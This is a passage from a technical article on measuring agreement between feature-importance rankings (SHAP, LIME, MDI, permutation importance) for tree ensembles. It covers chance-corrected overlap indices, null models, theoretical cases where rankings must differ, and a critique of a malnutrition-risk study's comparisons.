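$$\hat\Phi=1-\frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_j s_j^2}{\frac{\bar k}{p}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{p}\right)},\qquad s_j^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,f_j(1-f_j)$$

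The denominator is the average variance under random selection. In the example, the four shared features and the eight that neither list contains have zero variance. The other two features each appear in only one list, so each has a variance of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Averaging over all 14 features gives a numerator of 1/14 = 0.071. The denominator is 5/14 × 9/14 = 0.230, and one minus the ratio is again 0.69. Nogueira and colleagues proved that the two measures are equal when every list has the same length. They also showed that, with two categories, their measure equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters such as doctors classifying patients.

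This makes it possible to summarise agreement among all four methods in one number. The XGBoost model's four top-five lists share an average of 3.67 features per pair, which gives a score of 0.59. On the scale that Nogueira and colleagues borrowed from work on kappa, values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. Their confidence intervals are less useful here because they require many independent samples, and these lists are four calculations on a single model.

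The next table shows how the correction affects one result, three shared features in the top five, as the total number of features changes.

| Features | Chance overlap | Probability of three or more | Feature agreement | Kuncheva index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.57 | 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 1.79 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 7% | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

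For top-five lists, a feature agreement of 0.60 is the lowest possible value with seven features but would be very surprising by chance with 100. List length also matters. With 14 features, the same agreement of 0.60 gives a chance-corrected index of 0.38 when the lists share three of the top five, but −0.40 when they share six of the top ten, because six is the minimum. Averaging raw overlaps across datasets with different $p$ or $k$ therefore mixes agreement between the methods with the effects of feature count and list length.

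The Jaccard index has the same problem. Random top-five lists from seven features have an average Jaccard index of 0.57, which would count as medium overlap on Rajbahadur and colleagues' scale. Kuncheva generated ten random orderings of ten features and found that the average Jaccard index rose with $k$, while the chance-corrected index stayed near zero.

Setting $k$ to a fixed percentage of the features equalises the chance level of feature agreement, $k/p$, across datasets, but not the chance level of rank agreement, which is 0.14 for COMPAS and 0.05 for a German credit dataset of 20 features. Krishna and colleagues compared these two datasets at matching percentages and found lower rank agreement for the credit data. They suggested the larger number of possible rankings as one reason.

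Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, make the same argument about DNA sequence models, whose explanations are often scored by how much they overlap a known binding pattern. Across 268 proteins, the overlap expected by chance varied by a factor of 3.6, purely because the patterns differ in length. Their corrected score, $(s-\pi)/(1-\pi)$ for an observed overlap $s$ and a chance level $\pi$, equals Kuncheva's index when $s=m/k$ and $\pi=k/p$. They use random placement to set the score's zero point, not to test whether a score is significantly above zero. The same caution applies to feature rankings. With 14 features, random rankings reach an index of 0.38 or higher one time in five, even though that value suggests moderate agreement.

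### Why random order is a weak null hypothesis

In the table above, increasing the number of features from 14 to 20 raises the index from 0.38 to 0.47 and cuts the probability from 20% to 7%. An analyst could get the same improvement by adding six columns of random numbers that both methods ranked near the bottom, even though the methods would agree no better about the features that matter.

Suppose only seven of the 14 features carry any signal, and every method ranks those seven first but orders them at random. Two top-five lists drawn from the same seven features share at least three, and 3.57 on average. They share four or more 52% of the time. If the methods ordered all 14 features at random, this would happen only 2.3% of the time, so an analyst using the conventional 5% threshold would call an overlap of four significant.

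That conclusion would be partly right, because the methods do agree on which half of the features matter. But analysts usually read a top-five overlap as evidence about those five features in particular, and in this example it is evidence only that they belong to the better half.

A few dominant features have a similar effect. If every method ranks the same three features in the top three, in any order, and ranks the other 11 at random, two top-five lists share 3 + 4/11 ≈ 3.36 features on average.

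Rank correlations over all the features have the same problem, even though they average zero for random rankings. With 7 useful and 7 useless features, 49 of the 91 pairs contain one of each. If two methods both rank the useful features above the useless ones but order the features within each group at random, Kendall's tau averages 49/91 = 0.54.

Han and Kim's DNA example shows how much the choice of null hypothesis can matter. They took overlap scores for two proteins from a published plot and divided them by the chance level. With random placement, the scores were 1.4 and 1.5 times chance. But binding sites tend to lie near the centre of the stretch of DNA given to the model, so an explanation could score well by highlighting the centre regardless of the sequence. When the chance level was adjusted for this, the same scores fell to 0.7 and 0.8 times chance.

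### Stronger null hypotheses

The simplest improvement is to divide the features into a strong group and a weak group, and shuffle the rankings only within each group. The division needs independent grounds, because basing it on the rankings being compared would be circular. With $s$ strong features, where $s$ is at least $k$, the overlap expected by chance becomes $k^2/s$.

Hwang and colleagues use a null model in which the two rankings are noisy copies of a shared one. In this Mallows model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to $q^d$, where $d$ is the number of feature pairs that it orders differently from the shared ranking and $q$ is between 0 and 1. A small $q$ keeps the copies close to the shared ranking. They consider this model more realistic than the hypergeometric distribution for repeated SHAP runs. It is also a harder baseline to exceed, since with 14 features and $q=0.4$,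 two copies have the same top feature about 43% of the time, compared with 7% for random rankings.

Values of $q$ around 0.4 were chosen because they roughly matched the variability already observed. The model therefore gives a scale for judging whether two runs differ by more than a typical amount, and it is presented as a reference range, not a significance test. Because it assumes a shared ranking, it can't help establish that two different methods have one.

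A third approach is to shuffle the outcomes and retrain the model. Shuffling breaks any connection between the features and the outcome, but preserves each feature's number of distinct values and its correlations with other features. Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance: a corrected feature importance measure*, do this repeatedly to estimate the importance scores each feature would get with no real signal, then calculate a p-value for its actual score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applies a related test to image classifiers, comparing explanations of a network trained on the true labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels. One explanation method, guided backpropagation, still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant for the second network.

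Loecher simulated a dataset of 120 rows in which the outcome was independent of all five features. One feature was continuous and the other four were categorical, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Both MDI and SHAP strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. Top-k lists from the two methods would therefore tend to overlap by more than the hypergeometric average, even though none of the features was related to the outcome.

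Neither Altmann and colleagues nor *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* measures the overlap between two explanation methods under shuffled labels. The following test, proposed here, combines their approach with top-k counts.

1. Shuffle the outcomes across the rows and leave the features alone.
2. Train the same kind of tree ensemble with the same settings, rank its features by both methods, and count the non-exact matches.
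3. Repeat this, say, 199 times.
4. If $b$ of the 199 counts are at least as large as the count for the real model, the p-value is $(b+1)/200$.

The chance level would probably differ between pairs of methods. On held-out rows, no feature helps a model trained on shuffled outcomes, so permutation importance should rank features almost at random and overlap with MDI about as much as the hypergeometric distribution predicts. SHAP and MDI would overlap more, if Loecher's result carries over. Sharing four of the top five features could therefore be strong evidence of agreement between permutation importance and MDI but unremarkable for SHAP and MDI. Where the rows are repeated observations of the same people, as in the data from Di Martino and colleagues, the shuffling would also have to keep each person's observations together, or the null models would lack structure that the real model could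 use.

High overlap under shuffled labels doesn't necessarily mean the methods are wrong. Trees grown on noise split on features with many distinct values, and their predictions depend on those splits, so SHAP and MDI may both be describing the model correctly. The shuffled-label test shows whether the overlap on the real labels exceeds what the algorithm and feature types would produce without any signal. If it doesn't, both methods may still be identifying features the model relies on, but the model may have picked up those features from noise.

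## What the four scores measure and when their rankings must differ

Two methods can rank a model's features differently even with unlimited data and exact calculations, because they measure different quantities. In one simple case, though, all four methods produce the same order.

### Where the four orders coincide

Suppose the model outputs $f(x)=\sum_j\beta_jx_j$ and the true outcome is that output plus random noise. The features are independent and share one distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

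Shuffling feature $j$ replaces $x_j$ with an independent draw $x_j'$ from the same distribution. The prediction changes by $\beta_j(x_j'-x_j)$, so the expected squared error rises by

$$\beta_j^2\,E\bigl[(x_j'-x_j)^2\bigr]=2\beta_j^2\sigma^2$$

This is the permutation importance under squared loss. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves a sample version for any least-squares linear model, even one with correlated features.

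For SHAP, revealing $x_j$ changes the expected output by $\beta_j(x_j-\mu)$, regardless of which features have already been revealed, so this change is the feature's Shapley value for the row. The global score is $|\beta_j|\,E|x_j-\mu|$.

*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) analyzes MDI for additive functions of independent, uniformly distributed features. As the sample grows, each feature's MDI approaches the variance it contributes, here $\beta_j^2\sigma^2$. Dividing it by the total MDI gives the feature's share of the explained variance. The proof requires trees that stop growing while their leaves still hold many rows. In fully grown trees, the MDI scores add up to the signal variance plus the noise variance, so some features' scores include noise variance.

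LIME gives the same order under further conditions. By default, its tabular software cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that for a linear function, the weight of feature $j$ approaches $\beta_j$ times the mean of $x_j$ in the row's own bin minus the average of its means in the other bins, with the subtraction done first. If all features have the same distribution and the same bins, this difference has the same average absolute value for each feature, so the global LIME ranking follows $|\beta_j|$. The result also assumes many altered copies, a negligible penalty and no feature selection.

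The table gives the large-sample scores for three features that are uniform between 0 and 1.

| Score | Formula | $\beta=3$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | $\beta^2/6$ | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| MDI | $\beta^2/12$ | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| SHAP | $\lvert\beta\rvert/4$ | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| LIME, four bins | $\lvert\beta\rvert/3$ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The order is the same in every row, but the top feature has 64% of the total under permutation importance and MDI, and 50% under SHAP and LIME.

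Tree ensembles only approximate a linear function, and LIME is the most sensitive of the four scores to the details. With five bins instead of four, a row in the middle bin gets a LIME weight of zero for that feature, however large the coefficient. This has little effect on the global score, which averages over rows and falls only from $|\beta|/3$ to $0.3|\beta|$. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for functions made of rectangular pieces, such as trees. The earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that LIME weights are roughly proportional to the slope of the function at the row, but a tree's output has no useful slope because it is flat between thresholds.

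### A reversal without estimation error

The order can change when features have different distributions. Let $f=x_1+0.05x_2$, where $x_1$ equals 1 in 1% of rows and 0 otherwise, and $x_2$ is an independent standard normal feature. For example, $x_1$ might mark a rare disease and $x_2$ a routine blood measurement. The model matches the outcome exactly.

The variance of $x_1$ is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and its permutation importance is twice that, 0.0198. The permutation importance of $x_2$ is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0.99 in 1% of rows and −0.01 in the other 99%, so its mean absolute value is 0.0198. For $x_2$, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.05 × 0.798 = 0.040.

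| Score | $x_1$ (rare, large effect) | $x_2$ (frequent, small effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.0198 | 0.005 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.0198 | 0.040 |

Permutation importance ranks $x_1$ first, with a score four times that of $x_2$, while SHAP ranks $x_2$ first, with a score twice that of $x_1$. The rankings differ because an effect of 1 counts 400 times as much as an effect of 0.05 under squared loss, but only 20 times as much in an average of absolute values. The reversal occurs for any coefficient of $x_2$ between about 0.025 and 0.1.

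MDI would approach 0.0099 for $x_1$ and 0.0025 for $x_2$, the same ranking as permutation importance. If LIME treats $x_1$ as a category, the weight of $x_1$ is close to 1 or −1 in every row, because LIME estimates the effect of changing the category, however rare the change is in the data. The LIME score for $x_2$ is about 0.05. Only SHAP ranks $x_2$ first, and this comes from how the SHAP values are averaged, not from the values themselves. Ranking by the mean squared SHAP value would give 0.0099 and 0.0025, which matches the other three rankings.

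### Explaining predictions and explaining accuracy

In both examples so far, the model was correct. Suppose instead that the true coefficient of feature $j$ is $b_j$ while the model uses $\beta_j$, with independent features as before. On held-out rows, the permutation importance is

$$(b_j^2+\beta_j^2)\sigma^2-(b_j-\beta_j)^2\sigma^2=2\,b_j\beta_j\,\sigma^2$$

The SHAP score is still $|\beta_j|\,E|x_j-\mu|$, which doesn't involve $b_j$. If the model uses a feature that has no real effect, $b_j$ is zero and so is the expected permutation importance, however strongly the predictions depend on the feature. SHAP could still rank that feature first. Both results would be correct, because the feature changes the predictions without making them more accurate.

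*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) makes the same distinction between sensitivity-based and performance-based global scores. MDI also reflects accuracy, but on the training rows. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a feature's MDI in a single tree equals the training R² of a linear model that uses only the tree's splits on that feature. A feature can therefore get a high MDI by fitting accidental patterns in the training data, a bias researchers have measured in simulations.

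### A predictor that appears twice

Correlated features often carry overlapping information, and exact duplicates are the extreme case. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two copies of one standard normal feature, $x_3$ is an independent standard normal feature, and the outcome is $x_1+0.6x_3$. If the data included only one copy, every score in this section would rank it above $x_3$.

Now suppose half of a forest's trees split on $x_1$ and never on $x_2$, while the other half split on $x_2$ and never on $x_1$. The forest's output is then $0.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.6x_3$. The table gives the large-sample scores. For LIME, $c$ is a constant that depends on the bins.

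| Score | Each copy | $x_3$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, whole forest | 0.50 | 0.72 | $x_3$ |
| Permutation importance, tree by tree | 1.00 | 0.72 | A copy |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.48 | $x_3$ |
| LIME | $0.5c$ | $0.6c$ | $x_3$ |
| MDI | 0.50 | 0.36 | A copy |
| Extra error after retraining without the feature | 0 | 0.36 | $x_3$ |

Duplicating a feature gives each copy half the original SHAP, LIME and MDI scores but only a quarter of the whole-forest permutation importance, because that score squares the coefficient. The top two features are both copies under MDI, but $x_3$ and one copy under SHAP. Permutation importance also depends on the version used. Breiman's version shuffles tree by tree and gives each copy the original feature's full importance in half the trees. scikit-learn shuffles one copy for the whole forest, and the intact copy reduces the loss of accuracy.

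*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) calls this loss of credit "masking" and proposes calculating a feature's permutation importance without the features correlated with it.

Boosting can divide the credit differently. If every tree in a boosted model happens to use $x_1$, the permutation scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 2, 0 and 0.72. All four methods then rank $x_1$ first and $x_2$ last. This shared ranking is correct for this model, but another model with identical predictions on real data could rely entirely on $x_2$.

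*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) argues that boosting tends to concentrate importance in this way. Because boosting builds its trees in sequence, an early and almost arbitrary choice between correlated features affects all the later trees. Over thousands of trees, SHAP importance builds up on whichever feature was chosen first. A random forest builds its trees independently and considers a random subset of features at each split, which gives both features a chance to be chosen.

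*Understanding the regulation of star formation within TNG100 galaxies on kpc-scales* (2026), a study of simulated galaxies, reports the opposite pattern. Its random forest concentrated importance on the strongest feature, while XGBoost spread it over the others. The forest considered every feature at each split, so the same slightly stronger predictor could be chosen in tree after tree. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the models' settings and on whether one correlated feature is clearly stronger. Neither finding supports a general rule that forests spread importance across correlated features and boosting concentrates it.

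Scornet's analysis shows that a single tree's MDI can be arbitrary for correlated features that aren't exact copies. In one of his models, the outcome is $X_1+X_2+\alpha X_3$, all three features are uniform between 0 and 1, and only $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated. When their correlation is 0.75 or more, the first split falls on one of them unless $\alpha$ is greater than 2. At a correlation of 0.75, their combined MDI is 0.29. One valid tree gives 0.27 of this to $X_1$ and 0.02 to $X_2$, while another does the reverse. Averaging over many varied trees can balance the two scores, but the combined MDI is still higher than it would be for two independent features. In a simulation with uneven correlations, *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports higher average MDI for noise features than for the features that determined the outcome.

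### Shuffling can create unrealistic rows

Permutation importance has a further problem with correlated features. Shuffling one column breaks its link with the others, so the model must make predictions for combinations of values that rarely or never occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy status, where shuffling pregnancy status would test the model on pregnant men.

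One simulation used a linear outcome with ten features, five of which had a coefficient of 1. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the right order for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When two of the five features had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models kept the right order, which suggests that the error comes from combining shuffling with flexible models.

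A simpler simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Where there was data, the forest's predictions varied mainly with $x_1$. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from whichever populated region its splits reached. These predictions depended on both features, so shuffling $x_2$ increased the error even though $x_2$ did not affect the outcome. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes a similar argument about nearly redundant features.

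Correlation can raise or lower a feature's permutation importance. It raised importance in the ten-feature simulation, where each correlated feature has its own effect, so together they carry a doubled signal that attracts extra splits. Whole-forest permutation importance fell in the duplicate example because the two columns divide one signal between them.

One alternative is to draw new values of the feature from its distribution given the other features. For two jointly normal features with correlation $\rho$ in a linear model, the importance of feature $j$ is then $2\beta_j^2\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho=0.9$, a feature with a coefficient of 1 scores $0.38\sigma^2$, less than the $0.5\sigma^2$ of an independent feature with half its coefficient. Retraining the model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it, gives similar rankings.

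Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest with 14 features on hourly bicycle rentals, then compared shuffling a feature with and without retraining. Temperature looked important under the usual out-of-bag shuffling, but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after the shuffle. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes further ways to reduce or eliminate the extrapolation that shuffling causes.

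### What permutation importance converges to

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, examined three versions of permutation importance in widely used software. For the scikit-learn version and Breiman's tree-by-tree version, under squared loss, the score approaches the sum of three terms as the sample grows:

1. the explained variance that would be lost without the feature, once the other features have made up what they can
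2. the corresponding amount if the feature were independent of the others
3. a term that grows with the dependence between features and has no clear interpretation.

The first term divided by the variance of the outcome is the total Sobol index, a standard measure in sensitivity analysis. For a linear function of two jointly normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the three terms are 0.19, 1 and 0.81 times $\beta_j^2\sigma^2$. They add up to the familiar $2\beta_j^2\sigma^2$, but only the first term, less than a tenth of the total, measures the accuracy that the model would lose without the feature.

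The third version, in the R package randomForestSRC, measures the error of the whole forest on out-of-bag rows, and its limit lacks the second term. Two packages can therefore rank the same features differently even with unlimited data. When the features are independent, all three versions give the same order, because the third term is zero and the first two are equal. The theory excludes exact duplicates, which is why the whole-forest and tree-by-tree scores could differ in the earlier table.

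Bénard and colleagues call permutation importance inconsistent because it doesn't converge to the total Sobol index when features are correlated. They propose Sobol-MDA, which does. To remove a feature from a tree, the algorithm sends each row down both branches wherever the tree splits on that feature. It then predicts the row's outcome as the average over the training rows that reach the same set of leaves. The score is the resulting increase in the forest's out-of-bag error, divided by the variance of the outcome. The method avoids retraining a forest for every feature.

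Sobol-MDA is designed to choose a small set of predictors, not to list every feature the model uses. Two strongly correlated features both get low scores, because the model loses little accuracy when only one is removed. In the duplicate example, each copy has a total Sobol index of zero, although most of the forest's accuracy depends on the pair. Sobol-MDA would still be above zero, because a tree that splits on only one copy can't use the other when the first is removed.

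### Interactions

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Let $f=x_1x_2+0.8x_3$, where all three features are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ has an effect on average, but changing either one reverses the sign of $x_1x_2$. The table assumes that every tree splits on both $x_1$ and $x_2$, in random order, and that LIME uses its default kernel width.

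| Score | $x_1$ and $x_2$, each | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| SHAP | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| MDI | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.22 | 1.60 |

Permutation importance ranks the interacting features first because shuffling either one destroys the whole product, so each is credited with the full increase in error. SHAP divides the product equally between them. In a single tree, all of the product's MDI goes to whichever of the two features the tree splits on second, and averaging over trees gives each feature half. LIME's linear model has no term for a product, and its small coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ arise only because LIME weights copies close to the row more heavily.

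MDI gave the same order as permutation importance in the rare-feature example but gives the same order as SHAP here, so which methods agree depends on the function.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement to two choices. The first is masking, which is how a method fills in the features it treats as unknown. Marginal masking ignores their correlation with the known features, and conditional masking respects it. The second is whether a method credits a feature with none of an interaction (a pure effect), a share of it (partial) or all of it (full). SHAP values are partial effects, and permutation importance in the example above counts the full effect.

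Their example is $f=3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$, where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 1 or −1 and $X_4$ tends to follow $X_3$. Under marginal masking, $X_1$ has a pure effect of zero and a full effect of $3x_1x_2$. $X_4$ has no interactions, but conditional masking adds the expected value of $X_3$ given $X_4$ to its effect of $2x_4$. They prove that if two explanations use the same masking, any difference between them consists of interaction terms.

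GRANITE uses recursive partitioning to divide the data into regions where two explanations differ as little as possible. Where $X_2=1$, for instance, the product is $3X_1$ and the pure and full effects are equal. The partition can show where a disagreement comes from. But GRANITE chooses the regions to minimise disagreement, so agreement within them isn't independent evidence of shared reliance.

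Global rankings can differ for reasons other than masking and interactions, because the scores can measure different things, such as single predictions, the variance of the output or the loss. GRANITE's definition of disagreement excludes this source of difference by holding fixed what the explanation measures. For example, permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP rank the features of $x_1+0.05x_2$ in opposite orders, even though the function has no interactions and its features are independent.

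### When MDI is a Shapley value

MDI and SHAP are mathematically related, though their definitions look different. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021) shows a connection for totally randomized trees, which choose the feature for each split at random. The result assumes that all features and the outcome are categorical, each split creates a branch for every category, and entropy measures impurity. With unlimited data and infinitely many trees, a feature's MDI then equals its Shapley value in a game where the value of a set of features is its mutual information with the outcome, which is how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

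In the eight-patient example from the start, fever alone gives 0.311 bits of information about illness, but it adds 0.5 bits if cough is known. Fever therefore gets an MDI of 0.311 in a tree that splits on fever first and 0.5 in a tree that splits on cough first. When the order is random, fever's average MDI is 0.406. The Shapley value averages over orders in the same way.

Ordinary random forests choose the best split from several candidate features, so the order in which features are used isn't random. A feature may rarely or never be chosen at certain points in the tree, and its contributions there get the wrong weight or drop out of the average. Two features that carry equal information in every context can then get different scores. Irrelevant features still score zero in the large-sample limit, but a relevant feature can also score zero if other features are always chosen over it. The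 sum of the scores also stays the same if the trees are fully grown.

Even where the theorem holds, the MDI and SHAP rankings can differ because the two methods apply the same rule for dividing credit to different quantities. MDI divides information about the true outcome, while SHAP divides the model's output.

### Agreement and shared ingredients

The examples show that rankings can have low overlap even when none of the methods is wrong. Two rankings can also agree because their methods share an assumption or a source of error, so agreement doesn't establish that either ranking is correct.

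Permutation importance, interventional SHAP and LIME all run the model on artificial rows that ignore correlations between features, as Garreau and von Luxburg note for LIME. If a forest makes odd predictions in regions with no data, all three methods can give an irrelevant feature credit for the same reason. The rankings they agree on would then accurately describe the forest's full input-output function, but would be misleading about its predictions for realistic rows. MDI and path-dependent SHAP avoid artificial rows, but both use the trees' splits and the number of training rows on each side. If the trees happen to rely more on one copy of a duplicated feature, both methods will score that copy higher.

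In an employee-turnover study from Amazon, Wang, Mao and colleagues trained an ensemble of LightGBM models on data from 1,470 employees, with 52 columns after one-hot encoding (*A Model Explanation Framework Aligning Shapley Contributions and Permutation Feature Importance*). They treated the permutation ranking as the ground truth and looked for the version of SHAP that matched it better.

| Pair of top-ten lists | Non-exact matches | Exact matches |
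|---|---|---|
| Permutation and interventional SHAP | 4 | 0 |
| Permutation and path-dependent SHAP | 3 | 0 |
| The two versions of SHAP | 2 | 0 |

Two random top-10 lists from 52 features would share 10²/52 = 1.9 features on average, so the two versions of SHAP, applied to the same model, overlapped about as much as chance would predict. Satisfaction with the work environment ranked second by permutation importance, third by interventional SHAP and 27th by path-dependent SHAP. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its correlation with three job roles, but the correlations they report are all below 0.014, which seems far too weak to explain it.

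They recommend interventional SHAP because it matched the permutation ranking better, though the difference in the top ten is a single feature. The permutation ranking is also doubtful as a ground truth, since its own top ten includes the employee number, presumably an arbitrary identifier. Permutation importance and interventional SHAP both ignore correlations when they replace values, so this test may favour interventional SHAP because of that shared limitation. An analyst who chooses a SHAP setting for its overlap with permutation importance can't cite that overlap as independent evidence of shared reliance.

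## The malnutrition study that reported exact and non-exact matches

Di Martino and colleagues trained models to detect malnutrition risk every week, using records from an Italian long-term care facility. Residents or their carers logged meals in an app, and a connected scale measured body composition. The records cover four periods between March 2018 and December 2021. They excluded a fifth period because 85% of its diet data was invalid.

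Each row describes one resident in one week. The outcome, normal or at risk, comes from the short form of the Mini Nutritional Assessment (MNA-SF), a clinical questionnaire. Clinicians assessed residents at the end of each month, so neighbouring weeks usually have the same label. Some residents couldn't use the scale because of physical impairments, so there are two overlapping datasets.

| | Without body composition | With body composition |
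|---|---|---|
| Residents | 42 | 27 |
| Weekly rows | 1,599 | 1,057 |
| Features | 10 | 14 |
| Rows labelled at risk | 32.8% | 31.3% |

Six of the ten features describe the resident: age, sex, physical activity, cognitive test score (MMSE), number of chronic illnesses and number of drug treatments. The other four are average daily intakes of cereals, animal protein, vegetables and fruit. The larger set adds BMI, fat mass index, basal metabolic rate and body water percentage.

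The researchers compared several types of model and kept a random forest, an XGBoost model and a LightGBM model for each dataset. They ranked each model's features by SHAP, LIME, MDI and MDA (permutation importance measured as the loss in accuracy). Each model's four rankings form six pairs, so the six models give 36 comparisons at each of $k$ = 1, 3 and 5.

### How often the rankings matched

At least two of the top three features were the same in 25 of the 36 comparisons (69%), and at least three of the top five were the same in 33 (92%). Independent random rankings would reach those levels in about 5 and 13 comparisons, respectively. The next table gives the average number of matches, calculated from the study's counts, with the chance level in brackets.

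| $k$ | Non-exact, 14 features | Exact, 14 features | Non-exact, 10 features | Exact, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 (0.07) | 0.67 (0.07) | 0.44 (0.10) | 0.44 (0.10) |
| 3 | 1.83 (0.64) | 0.83 (0.21) | 1.72 (0.90) | 0.67 (0.30) |
| 5 | 3.33 (1.79) | 1.17 (0.36) | 3.94 (2.50) | 1.06 (0.50) |

Every average is well above chance. Agreement on first place is especially clear for the models with body composition, where BMI ranks first in 10 of the 12 rankings. At $k=5$ the average overlap is higher without body composition (3.94 against 3.33), but chance accounts for the whole difference, because those models have ten features rather than 14. The overlap exceeds chance by 1.44 features without body composition and by 1.55 with it.

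Agreement varied considerably between pairs of methods. The last column below shows how many exact matches to expect if the shared features were randomly ordered within the lists.

| Pair, top five | Mean non-exact | Mean exact | Exact if order were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and MDA | 4.50 | 2.33 | 0.90 |
| SHAP and MDI | 3.67 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| MDI and MDA | 3.67 | 1.67 | 0.73 |
| SHAP and LIME | 3.50 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
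| LIME and MDA | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| LIME and MDI | 3.17 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All 36 comparisons | 3.64 | 1.11 | 0.73 |

SHAP, MDI and MDA agree only moderately on which features rank highest and in what order. LIME shares more than three features on average with each of the other methods, but its order is essentially unrelated to theirs. The overall average of 1.11 exact matches does not show this difference.

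The written summary of these results reports three cases in which two methods have the same top three features, but the tables show four. It omits LIME and MDA for LightGBM without body composition. It also describes the three cases as equal rankings, although only one of them, SHAP and MDA for XGBoost with body composition, has the features in the same order. The "perfect matches" it mentions while discussing exact matches are pairs of top-five lists that contain the same features but have only one to three exact matches out of five.

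One count in the tables is impossible. For the random forest without body composition, LIME and MDI are listed as sharing only two of their top five features, but each shares four with SHAP, so they must have at least three in common. If the other entries are right, correcting this count raises the number of comparisons with three or more shared features to 34 and the LIME–MDI average to at least 3.33. The overall pattern does not change.

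### The argument from non-exact matches

There were few exact matches, but Di Martino and colleagues gave this little weight because features ranked next to each other usually had similar importance scores. They still took the many non-exact matches as a sign that each model "mainly focuses on the same predictors".

The claim that the scores are close is plausible but hard to check. For the boosted models, the study lists the features in order, without scores. It shows the random forest scores in plots, but the argument cites no intervals or repeated runs, so readers can't tell whether the gaps are small compared with how much the scores would vary if the analysis were repeated. The concern about unstable order is realistic, since *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed can change which feature comes first when features are correlated.

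Similar scores don't easily explain the larger disagreements, which go beyond XGBoost's ranking of sex. In the LightGBM model with body composition, MDI ranks fat mass index second, but it is outside the top five under SHAP and MDA. Physical activity is in the top three under SHAP, LIME and MDA but outside the top five under MDI.

If neighbouring features have nearly equal scores all the way down the ranking, whether the fifth or sixth feature makes the top five is as arbitrary as the order of the second and third. The argument that close scores make exact positions unreliable but leave top-five membership reliable therefore holds only if importance drops clearly around the cut-off.

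Saying that the model focuses "mainly" on five features also requires such a drop. If importance declines gradually over 14 features, the model doesn't focus on five of them, even if every method picks the same five. Settling this for each method would require the top five features' share of total importance, not just the lists.

The results better support the weaker conclusion that the methods broadly agree about which features belong in the upper part of the ranking. Even this agreement may not be very specific. Suppose every method ranked the six resident features above the four diet features but ordered the features within each group at random. Two top-five lists from the ten-feature models would then share 25/6 ≈ 4.17 features on average, more than the 3.94 observed. The methods didn't do exactly this, because vegetable intake, a diet feature, appears in six of the eight boosted lists.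 But an average near 4 can arise without any agreement about which resident features matter most. With body composition, the same calculation gives 25/10 = 2.5, and the observed 3.33 is clearly higher.

Di Martino and colleagues describe agreement between methods as only a preliminary evaluation of stability and robustness. They say that firmer conclusions would require further work, such as testing how the models respond to small changes in the input.

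### Thirty-six comparisons, 24 rankings

The 36 comparisons behind a count like "33 of 36" are not independent. They come from only 24 rankings, four for each of six models, and each ranking is used in three comparisons. Once some of the overlaps within a model are known, the others can vary only a little, which is why the impossible count could be detected.

In the three models without body composition, SHAP and MDA have the same top five features. LIME therefore has the same number of non-exact matches with SHAP as with MDA, and so does MDI. This means six of the 18 pairwise comparisons in these models repeat another one.

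The models are also related, because all three in each dataset learned from the same residents and two of the three use gradient boosting. The 27 residents with body measurements are also among the 42 in the larger dataset. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) bases its inference on participants instead of rows, and by that standard the larger dataset has 42 independent cases rather than 1,599.

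So it would be wrong to treat the 36 comparisons as independent trials and calculate a p-value from them. The averages usefully describe these six models, but having 36 comparisons doesn't show how well those averages would generalize to another facility, or even to a second sample from this one.

### What SHAP–MDA agreement can support

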